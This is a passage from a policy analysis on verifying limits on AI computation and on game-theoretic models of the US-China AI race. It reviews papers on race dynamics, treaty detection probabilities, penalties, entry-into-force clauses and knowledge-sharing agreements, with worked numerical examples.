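In their example of a company that is slowing down, capabilities research takes 20% of the computation and serving customers takes 51%.

The company's training on customers' conversations is listed separately because it turns a commercial service into a source of research data. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by outside AI systems.

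The random project descriptions are a useful check. If misclassified projects made up a tenth of the computation a company reported as "other research", a random sample of 30 projects, weighted by computation, would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method would be reliable during a real slowdown, because a company that had to cut its research would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out the stronger audit on a leading AI company.

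It also assumes that auditors can deal with the two attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most. A company could use computation outside its own reported fleet, or it could classify capabilities research as something else. Both can happen without an outright lie, as staff gradually learn which descriptions give the desired result. Dean and Larsen would add legal penalties for false reports, but acknowledge that executives might still deceive auditors or employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

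If the error is 6% of all the company's computation, it is tolerable for some rules but far too large for others. A company with a 20% cap on capabilities research might be using 26%, almost a third over the cap but still far below 66%. For a fleet equal to 1.7 million H100s, at the rates in the earlier examples, 6% is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or about 70% of what Grok 4 required. A disclosure this accurate could therefore confirm a broad slowdown but not rule out a large secret run.

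The published percentages disclose no code or data, but the auditor's database contains both, along with transcripts of many conversations. A state could hardly give a rival's auditor open access to it, so the checks would have to take place in something like Cankaya's sealed room. The percentages also give away more than a single total does. A jump in the research share would reveal a change of strategy, and the idle-hardware figure would show how often a site broke down. States would probably want to publish such figures less often than every two weeks.

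### Whether to verify inference or training first

Researchers disagree about whether to verify inference or training first. Much recent work has focused on inference, partly because it is easier. Participants at the AViD workshop thought that proving which model is running was technically manageable and commercially useful, since developers also want to know if an insider has altered a model. The workshop's report treats evidence of how much computation training used as a direction for future research.

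Inference would also be the natural place to begin if states agreed to stop training for a time. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could require companies to use their chips only to serve customers and leave the rest idle. This would amount to a pause without requiring auditors to decide which research was acceptable. But companies could still generate data for later training and make inference more efficient, so they would have made some progress by the time training resumed.

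An inference-only rule also depends on a clear difference between inference and training, but reinforcement learning blurs that difference because it uses inference to generate the model's attempts at a task. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective for this reason. Stronger measures, such as accounting for more than 95% of the computation on the monitored machines, could probably gain governments at least a year if introduced early enough. According to a later addition to the paper, governments could develop such measures at short notice.

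*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* gives the main reason for working on training verification now. Several laws identify high-impact models by the total computation used to train them, but no technical method exists to verify training, so regulators depend on what developers report. Better proofs of inference would not give regulators a way to check those reports.

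The right order therefore depends on whether states want to halt training or only limit it, as Lui's warning about inference-only verification suggested. For a halt, they could start with inference and checks for unused capacity, but an agreement that limits training, like Daley's, would need evidence about training from the beginning. Proof that a company answered its customers with an approved model cannot show whether training the next model took 9 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

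## Why restraint is not a dominant strategy in the AI race

Verification can show whether a state is keeping to a limit, but the state must first have a reason to accept one. Each government must separately decide whether to slow its own AI development, whether to join an agreement, and whether to obey it after joining. A state might refuse to slow down alone but sign a treaty that also bound its rival, or it might sign and then cheat. The incentives to slow down without a treaty show what an agreement would have to change.

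A strategy is dominant if it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Restraint is not dominant in most models of the AI race, because a state that holds back while its rival races is less likely to win and still shares the danger. If restraint were dominant, both states would slow down without inspectors.

### A model with four numbers

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets there first. The outcome depends on four numbers:

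- **A** is the payoff to the country that is first.
- **B** is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- **c** is the cost to each country of the extra risk if either one accelerates. The risk includes misuse, war and loss of control over the AI.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats an accelerating rival. It is below one half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3.

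| What the countries do | One country's expected payoff | At c = 1 | At c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Only its rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 4 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (6.6 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3.4). Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever:

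(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is the gain from outpacing a rival. In the example, accelerating raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than coming second, so the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

When c is 2, the inequality reverses, and the race becomes a coordination game with two stable outcomes. An outcome is stable if neither country can gain by abandoning it alone. Mutual restraint is stable because a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by holding back and 5.6 by accelerating. Mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 4 by keeping up and only 2.4 by holding back.

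Restraint is never a dominant strategy in this model, because accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival however large c becomes. Both countries lose c as soon as either accelerates, even if the more careful one wins, so a country that holds back while its rival accelerates does not avoid that loss and lowers its payoff by 1.6.

A larger c reduces how much each country has to trust the other. A country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do the same with probability greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. At a c of 2 it would need to be more than 80% confident, and at a c of 4 more than 40%. Verification could supply that confidence, but it would not be enough at a c of 1, because a country would then accelerate even if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

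### Repetition and detection

In a real race, each country can respond to what the other did the year before. If both know which year will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that year. Each will therefore race in the last year whatever the other does, so a threat to retaliate then can't deter anyone the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so neither country holds back at any point. If neither knows when the race will end, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint.

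Abraham and colleagues adapt this standard result to a race that ends when someone builds AGI. In each round there is a probability p that nobody does, and the countries then collect interim returns from the AI they have so far. If each country must choose one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when:

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < M − F

M is a country's interim return in a round when both countries hold back, and F is its return when it accelerates alone. If c is 1 and p is 0.9, M would have to exceed F by about 0.07. That margin is small, but faster development would normally give a country better products to sell in the meantime, which would make F larger than M.

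The condition is easier to meet if countries can retaliate. Under a grim trigger strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Ignoring interim returns, we again assume that c is 1 and the chance of AGI in each round is 10%. A country that accelerates alone has a 10% chance of gaining 0.6 because AGI arrives before its rival can react. It has a 90% chance of losing 1, because the rival then accelerates too and both can expect 5 instead of 6. Cheating therefore has an expected gain of 0.06 and an expected loss of 0.9, so restraint is stable even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

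Retaliation deters cheating only if the rival notices it. In this example, the rival would need at least a 7% chance of detecting acceleration in each round. If the chance of AGI rose to 50% a round, the required chance of detection would be 60%, so monitoring has to improve as AGI gets closer. Under a grim trigger, one false alarm would also start a permanent race.

The speed of detection matters as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their pace at any time, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop AI. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood never falls as the gap grows. A firm's profits rise at rate α with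 its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on λ, a measure of the risk of disaster during a race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and two firms that are level with safety research cannot keep to its pace indefinitely.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and an unrestrained race is not.

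With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Above the upper boundary, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This is possible because the leader's progress determines the risk. In the RAND model, by contrast, a country cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In the middle range, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. With a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, the maximum tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a λ of 0.9 as at 0.6. Holding back compute reports for 30 days to protect secrets would therefore make restraint harder to sustain, especially between states that thought the risk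 was moderate.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines a race in which the risks are high. Each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rival stops, but when the firms cannot monitor each other perfectly, the game becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Many people who oppose a pause assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, argues that it is more like a stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to leave. In its model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A side that wins safely gains W and the other loses W. With probability q the winner loses control of its AI, which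 costs both sides D. Building alone then yields (1 − q)W − qD, and mutual restraint is stable if this is no more than zero, which means that:

q ≥ W/(W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have publicly put the risk at 10% or more. But at any q below 1, a side whose rival is racing still does better by racing, as in the RAND model. The essay's title also overstates its result, because below the threshold its model is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay and the RAND paper describe the same game structure, and which version applies depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology to be.

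*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also concludes that mutual restraint could be stable. It argues that states have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give them a decisive military advantage, and that the risks of war and loss of control are highest in that same case.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The paper argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. But its formula leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do, so it assumes the point in dispute.

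*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round they end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does the possibility of sudden "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help, so the two findings conflict and repetition is not a dependable remedy. Cooperation may become possible in Root's model once it includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment.

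Accumulating risk can make mutual restraint better for both players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 in a round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely, so without a risk of disaster neither has a reason to want restraint. Over a whole race, each earns 59 if both develop safely, and 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster if both develop unsafely. Both are therefore better off developing safely once the risk exceeds about 13%, although unsafe development remains tempting in every round.

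Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster will not stop a race that has already begun. Suppose that AGI is worth V to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other, that deploying it costs I, and that it works safely with probability π. If it fails, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are:

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

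Second: −(1 − π)D

The cost of disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. With I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20, a state prefers to deploy first once V exceeds 1.25, even though it expects a net loss until V reaches 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

This result assumes that the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting cannot make anyone safer. It resembles the case of an accelerating rival in the RAND model, and it doesn't rule out a stable agreement made earlier. Tan expects reliable monitoring to help while it shows that a rival is far from success, because the leading state then has time to wait. Near the end of the race, monitoring could do harm, because a lagging state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

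### Unequal states

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and the same chance of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state lead and make the risk depend on who wins. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses to focus on safety can still win and causes none. Pausing therefore reduces the danger even if the rival races, so restraint can be dominant.

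They measure the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Racing is dominant |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable |
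| Above 8.9 | Pausing is dominant |

The upper boundary falls to 2.2 if the uncertainty doubles, because extra speed then does less to improve a state's chances.

Now suppose one state would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should pause whatever its rival does once the cost exceeds about 1. Below 3.7, the laggard should race against a pausing leader, because this raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Above 3.7, both states pause. The laggard would still race against a racing leader until the cost reached 16.8, but it knows the leader will not race. A clear lead can therefore make a pause possible even when restraint is dominant only for the leader.

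Roussel and colleagues conclude that conditions for a pause are probably still limited but may be improving, citing growing public concern and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of worry, but they don't show how heavily governments would weigh the harm of a catastrophe when deciding whether to race.

### Different beliefs about the danger

One worried government is not enough for mutual restraint. Suppose the worried country in the RAND example puts c at 2 and its rival puts it at 1. The worried country would hold back if its rival did, but the rival will accelerate whatever the worried country does. If the worried country knows this, its best reply is to accelerate too.

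Even shared concern about disaster can speed up the race if each state trusts only itself. Suppose that a state in Tan's model thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With a D of 20, deploying first prevents an expected loss of 2, twice the cost of deployment. The state would deploy first even if AGI had no other value, and the worse it thought a disaster would be, the stronger its incentive to go first. Tan calls this advantage the "saviour premium".

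### More than one winner

Coming first may be worth less than the models assume. If B rose from 2 to 6 in the RAND example, the gain from outpacing a rival would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, so even a c of 1 would produce a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a late developer might benefit from copying the leader. If second place were worth more than first, restraint would be the dominant strategy.

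States could also agree to share the benefits. In Tan's example, giving the loser about 44% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before the two states' combined expected benefits exceeded the risks. But the winner would have to hand over that share when it was strongest, and the loser might not trust it to.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, racing would add to the danger, so mutual restraint could become the only stable outcome when the risk is high.

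More competitors can make restraint harder. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though each would expect to be worse off if it achieved AGI.

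## When joining beats staying out

Without a treaty, a state that limits its AI computation may find that its rival has not done the same. A treaty can remove that danger if its limits apply only after both rivals have joined. Joining may still be a bad choice, depending on what verification reveals, how reliably it detects cheating and what membership is worth.

### A game in two stages

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what either government would gain. In the first stage, two identical states each decide whether to join an agreement that limits training runs. Signing is free. If either stays out, no limit applies and both race. If both join, verification begins, and in the second stage each state either obeys or secretly cheats. Six quantities determine the outcome:

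- **R** is the value to each state of mutual, verified restraint.
- **P** is the value to each state of racing.
- **L** is the disclosure loss from verification.
- **G** is the extra gain from cheating.
- **F** is what a cheat loses if the other side detects it.
- **d** is the detection probability.

It is easiest to start with the second stage. A state that obeys gets R − L. If it cheats while its rival obeys, it can expect R − L + G − dF. Obeying is at least as good when:

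dF ≥ G

If each state expects the other to obey, it faces these payoffs in the first stage:

| | Rival joins | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | R − L | P |
| **Stay out** | P | P |

When R − L > P, joining is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than staying out and sometimes better. It is better if the rival also joins, and if the rival stays out, both choices lead to the same race.

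Suppose R is 10, P is 6, G is 4 and F is 6. A state will then join if its disclosure loss is below 4, and obey if the detection probability is at least two-thirds.

| Design | d | L | Value of joining and obeying (racing is worth 6) | Expected penalty for cheating (the gain is 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive inspection | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 5.4 | Nobody joins |
| Scale-only disclosure | 0.7 | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | Both join and obey |
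| Weaker scale-only disclosure | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 | Members would cheat |

Intrusive inspection would deter cheating, but it would harm each state more than the agreement would benefit it. Disclosing only the scale of computation deters cheating and still leaves each state better off joining. At a detection probability of 0.5, however, a member could expect a payoff of 10 from cheating and 9 from obeying. Both states can work this out before they sign, so neither can count on the other's restraint, which was the reason to join.

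The successful design passes the test for obedience by only 0.2, and it would fail if the detection probability fell from 0.7 to 0.65. The states could compensate for weaker detection with a larger penalty. If the penalty F were 8, a detection probability of 0.5 would be just enough to pass.

### Why joining is only weakly dominant

Both states staying out is also a stable outcome of this game, because a state that signs alone changes nothing. If signing alone does a state no harm, even a small chance that its rival will sign is a reason to sign. But a government may lose political support at home for signing a treaty that never takes effect. If that loss is 0.5, a state gains 3 by signing when its rival signs and loses 0.5 when its rival doesn't. It should then sign only if it thinks the chance of its rival signing is above about 14%.

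Joining would be strictly dominant if it were better whatever the rival did. That requires a benefit to members, or a penalty for outsiders, that applies even when the rival stays out. If signing added 0.5 to a state's payoff, a lone signer would get 6.5 instead of 6, and two members that both complied would get 9.5 each. But a lone signer of a two-state agreement has no fellow members to provide the benefit, so third countries would have to provide it, for example by selling chipmaking equipment on better terms to whichever state had signed.

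A treaty that binds the first signer even if its rival stays out fails for a different reason. Suppose that holding back while the rival races is worth 3. If the rival stays out, a state gets 3 by joining and 6 by staying out. If the rival has joined and must hold back, the state gets 9 by joining and 14 by staying out, because it can then race without inspections or penalties. Staying out is therefore strictly dominant, which leaves both states in the prisoner's dilemma the treaty was meant to solve.

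The MIRI Technical Governance Team reaches the same conclusion about superintelligence. It argues that if only the leading country halted, the second-place country would catch up and continue.

### How long an agreement can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model that also has separate tests for joining and obeying. Two countries consider pausing their most advanced AI development. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, the follower accepts or refuses, and each country then pauses or secretly advances. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its programme.

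In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds, but detection leads to a race, which is worth 2.2 less than success. By the rule dF ≥ G, a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter cheating. This is much lower than the two-thirds in the simple game, because the loss from detection is far larger than the gain from cheating.

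The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still. For a 32% chance of detection within that time, monitoring has to produce an average of 0.032 discoveries a month. Each country would lose 0.86 from this monitoring, much less than the 1.5 it gains from restraint.

The cost of monitoring rises during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. A follower that began cheating after 24 months would need only 5.7 months to overtake the leader, so monitoring would have to work about twice as fast. Monitoring would then cost each country 1.8, more than the agreement was worth. With these numbers, the two countries can sustain a pause only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

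Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm from disclosing secrets. At the start of the pause, each country's payoff is 0.64 higher than in a race, after subtracting the resources used for monitoring. If disclosing secrets harmed a country by more than that, it would prevent the agreement even if monitoring worked well. The values are invented, so the dates are not forecasts, but the direction of the result matters for a compute limit because, if states keep adding chips, a system that deters cheating in the first year may be too slow in the third.

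Gan also shows that an open race remains a stable outcome after both countries have signed. If each expects the other to cheat, neither wants to be the only one holding back. The first stage of the simple game depends on the expectation that both countries will obey, and signatures alone do not create that expectation.

### False accusations and coverage

An honest state may also suffer if faulty equipment or a mistaken analyst makes it look guilty. Let a be the probability that this happens to a state that obeys, and suppose that a false accusation costs it the same F. The two tests become:

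Obeying: (d − a)F ≥ G

Joining: R − L − aF > P

Scale-only disclosure narrowly passed the original test for obedience, but a 5% risk of false accusation makes it fail. The expected penalty for cheating then exceeds the expected penalty for obeying by 3.9 instead of 4.2, which is less than the gain of 4 from cheating. The states could restore obedience by raising the penalty F to about 6.2. But if the risk of false accusation were 30%, no penalty would work, because deterring cheating would take a penalty of at least 10, which would leave honest members no better off than in a race.

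A model posted on an online forum in 2026 examines this range of workable penalties for companies that develop AI. Its author says they have no formal training in computer science or game theory. The model also ties the value of membership to coverage, the share of the world's advanced AI capacity that is inside the agreement and credibly verified. In the model, membership is worth 0.8 to a company at full coverage and 0.48 at 60% coverage, while staying out is worth zero.

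The other values in the example are as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of following the rules | 0.20 |
| Additional gain from cheating | 0.35 |
| Cost of hiding a violation | 0.10 |
| Chance that a cheat receives the penalty | 50% |
| Chance that an honest company receives it | 6% |

A cheat gains 0.35, saves the 0.20 that compliance would have cost and spends 0.10 on concealment. The smallest penalty that deters it is:

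(0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.06) ≈ 1.02

The largest penalty at which an honest company still wants to join is:

(0.48 − 0.20)/0.06 ≈ 4.67

The chosen penalty of 1.46 makes joining better than staying out by 0.19, the same margin by which obeying is better than cheating. At that penalty, joining is better than staying out only if coverage exceeds 36%. If coverage fell from 60% to 30%, honest companies would prefer to stay out. If the chance of catching a cheat fell from 50% to 25%, members would prefer to cheat.

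Both larger penalties and better detection deter cheating, but larger penalties also discourage honest companies from joining. Reducing false accusations deters cheating and makes honest companies more willing to join. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are invented and the model fits companies better than rival states. It sets the value of staying out at zero, while a state that stays out of an arms agreement may do very well or very badly depending on what its rival does. The model also assumes that somebody can impose the penalty.

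### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court can make the United States or China pay F, so their agreement would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member would join, obey and punish violations out of its own interest. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing environmental treaties can do little better than no cooperation at all.

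The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint in a repeated race, but Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that members of a treaty can renegotiate it. Punishment also hurts the countries that carry it out, so they may prefer to forgive the cheat. Two countries can still sustain full cooperation when renegotiation is possible, but three or more may be unable to.

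A threat also has to be credible, and severe punishments are often less credible because they do more harm to the punisher. This is especially true in an AI race, where fear of catastrophe can make states want an agreement but also make them less willing to punish cheating by racing. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers cheating prefers to resume racing, because racing is worth 1 and waiting only 0.6. But in a scenario where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat to resume is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower from cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable.

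Barrett separates participation from compliance and argues that participation is the harder problem. The worst thing a member can do is behave as though it had never joined. If the other members can deter countries from staying out with a credible punishment, they can deter smaller violations with smaller punishments, so they get compliance "free-of-charge", as Barrett puts it.

This argument is less reassuring for AI because it assumes that members can see violations. In the simple game, the design with a detection probability of 0.5 is attractive to each state, but its members would still cheat. Barrett's reasoning applies only once verification can detect violations reliably enough to deter cheating.

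### Conditional entry into force

Almost all international environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. Similarly, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

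In laboratory experiments, these clauses worked very well when the best outcome needed everyone to take part. When it needed only some of the players, they often failed to form groups that would have benefited them, perhaps because they resented those who would gain without contributing. An agreement between two rivals is closer to the first case, since neither wants to hold back without the other.

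However, the clause must name both states. A requirement based on a share of the world's chips could bring the agreement into force without one of them, as the Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States. The agreement also should not require a state to declare its chips until both have joined. Otherwise, the first signer would bear part of the loss from disclosure even if its rival never signed.

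A minimum-participation clause protects early signers but does not give anyone a reason to sign. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Kyoto's clause did little to change what countries did. Conditional offers had a poor record too. Europe went to Kyoto offering to cut its emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same, but they refused, and it settled for 8%.

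Kyoto also failed to punish members that broke its limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could escape this penalty by demanding a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part. In 2005 Canada's emissions were 30% above its target.

The Montreal Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals between members and outsiders. Members never had to impose the ban, but the threat was credible because production would otherwise have moved to countries that had not joined, which gave members their own reason to carry it out. Rich members also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. When Russia threatened to break the rules, the other members warned that they might restrict its trade, and the warning worked.

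Barrett warns against treating Montreal as a universal model, since ozone loss harmed every country and the substitutes were fairly cheap. The comparison is still useful because both treaties had minimum-participation clauses, so Montreal's additional incentives to join and comply help explain why it was much more successful.

### Leaving after joining

A state can also lose by joining an agreement that later collapses. It then has to race after disclosing information that it cannot take back, so it gets P − L instead of P. Let x be the probability that the agreement collapses before it has brought any benefit. Joining pays only if:

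x < 1 − L/(R − P)

In the simple game, a state with a disclosure loss of 1 should join unless it puts the chance of an early collapse at 75% or more. With a disclosure loss of 3, that threshold falls to 25%. Joining is no longer weakly dominant once a rival can sign, collect information and leave, but the state loses much less when this happens if it has disclosed only how much computation it runs.

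The right to leave can encourage states to join, because they may later change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider began building one, members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Nearly three-quarters of a sample of 86 international agreements have longer notice periods.

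MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much stricter. A departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Such terms make an agreement more durable, but they would be harder to accept for a government that doubts its rival or its own future judgement.

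### Chips, markets and shared benefits

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes rewarding countries that join a coalition and putting pressure on those that don't. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and poorer members would receive technical help. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members would also ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries, partly to keep companies that bear the cost of compliance from being undercut.

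In the simple game, a cost of k to outsiders changes the test for joining to:

R − L > P − k

If the penalty k is 2, staying out is worth only 4, so states would accept even intrusive inspection, which leaves them with 5. The penalty would have pushed them into an agreement that is worse for them than the original race, which was worth 6. A benefit worth 2 to each member would also make intrusive inspection acceptable, but would leave both states with 7.

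Governments may also resist coercion even when resisting is expensive. Barrett points out that countries might retaliate against trade penalties they consider unfair and start a trade war. Countries that threaten penalties must be willing to bear the cost of imposing them.

Restrictions on chips come closer to the Montreal ban, because members would have their own reason to slow an outsider's AI development. They would work best against countries that depend on the United States, China or both. According to the MIRI team, a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That assumes the United States and China have both joined. If one of them stayed out, it would have its own chip companies, allies and markets, and the other might already be restricting its access to chips as much as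 possible. Offering to lift those restrictions might then do more to persuade it to join than threatening new ones.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

A leader can also offer technology to its rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes an agreement in which the leader keeps developing AI and shares some of its discoveries, while the laggard stops trying to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would bring its owner lasting power. Only the laggard holds back under this agreement, but the proposal shows how an offer of knowledge can persuade a state to stop racing.

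In the model, each state decides each period whether to do research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and any discovery might be the breakthrough. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the agreement ends permanently and both return to pursuing their own interests.

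The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard receives useful technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree depends on the size of the gap between them. If ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up racing, sometimes without receiving anything in return. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are more valuable and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, there can be a "Goldilocks" effect, where the states cooperate only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, the states cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader is safe enough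 to stop sharing.

Sharing technology with the laggard can succeed where paying it to stop fails. While the leader pays, it moves further ahead, until it no longer needs to fear the laggard and can stop paying. The laggard expects this and races while it still has a chance. A single payment in advance fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. For some values in the model, the sharing agreement works even when the leader cannot detect secret research, because the laggard's small chance of winning is not worth the cost of research and the risk of accidents.

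Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and several were close to being able to build their own. The superpowers then added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. Today about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances and security guarantees, as well as the treaty, helped keep that number low. The evidence on nuclear assistance is mixed, since some studies found that countries that received it were more likely to pursue weapons.

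If members of a compute agreement shared knowledge, the laggard would gain more from joining. But the leader would have to hand over some of what it could keep secret by disclosing only the scale of its computation. It could share older discoveries or offer access to finished applications, but it would still be giving away more than the size of its training runs.

### The leader's objection

The simple game gives both states an even chance of winning a race, but a state that expects a lasting advantage may prefer to stay out even if verification reveals nothing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly increase a state's power. The state that expects to gain the most power from AI gives up the most by accepting a limit.

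Suppose that winning the race is worth 20, losing is worth nothing, and racing costs each state 4 in danger and expense. If p is a state's chance of winning, its value of racing is:

P = 20p − 4

At even odds, racing is worth 6, as before. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, it is worth 12, which is more than the 10 it would get from mutual restraint, so the leader stays out even when L is zero. Racing is worth zero to the laggard, which would gladly accept the agreement. Better verification won't persuade the leader to join, because it objects to the limit itself.

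The leader may be underestimating the danger of a race. If the harm to each state from racing were 8 instead of 4, a race would be worth only 8 to the leader, and it would join an agreement with a disclosure loss of 1. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that joining can benefit even a state with an 80% chance of winning. But the leader would join for this reason only if its government also believed the danger was greater.

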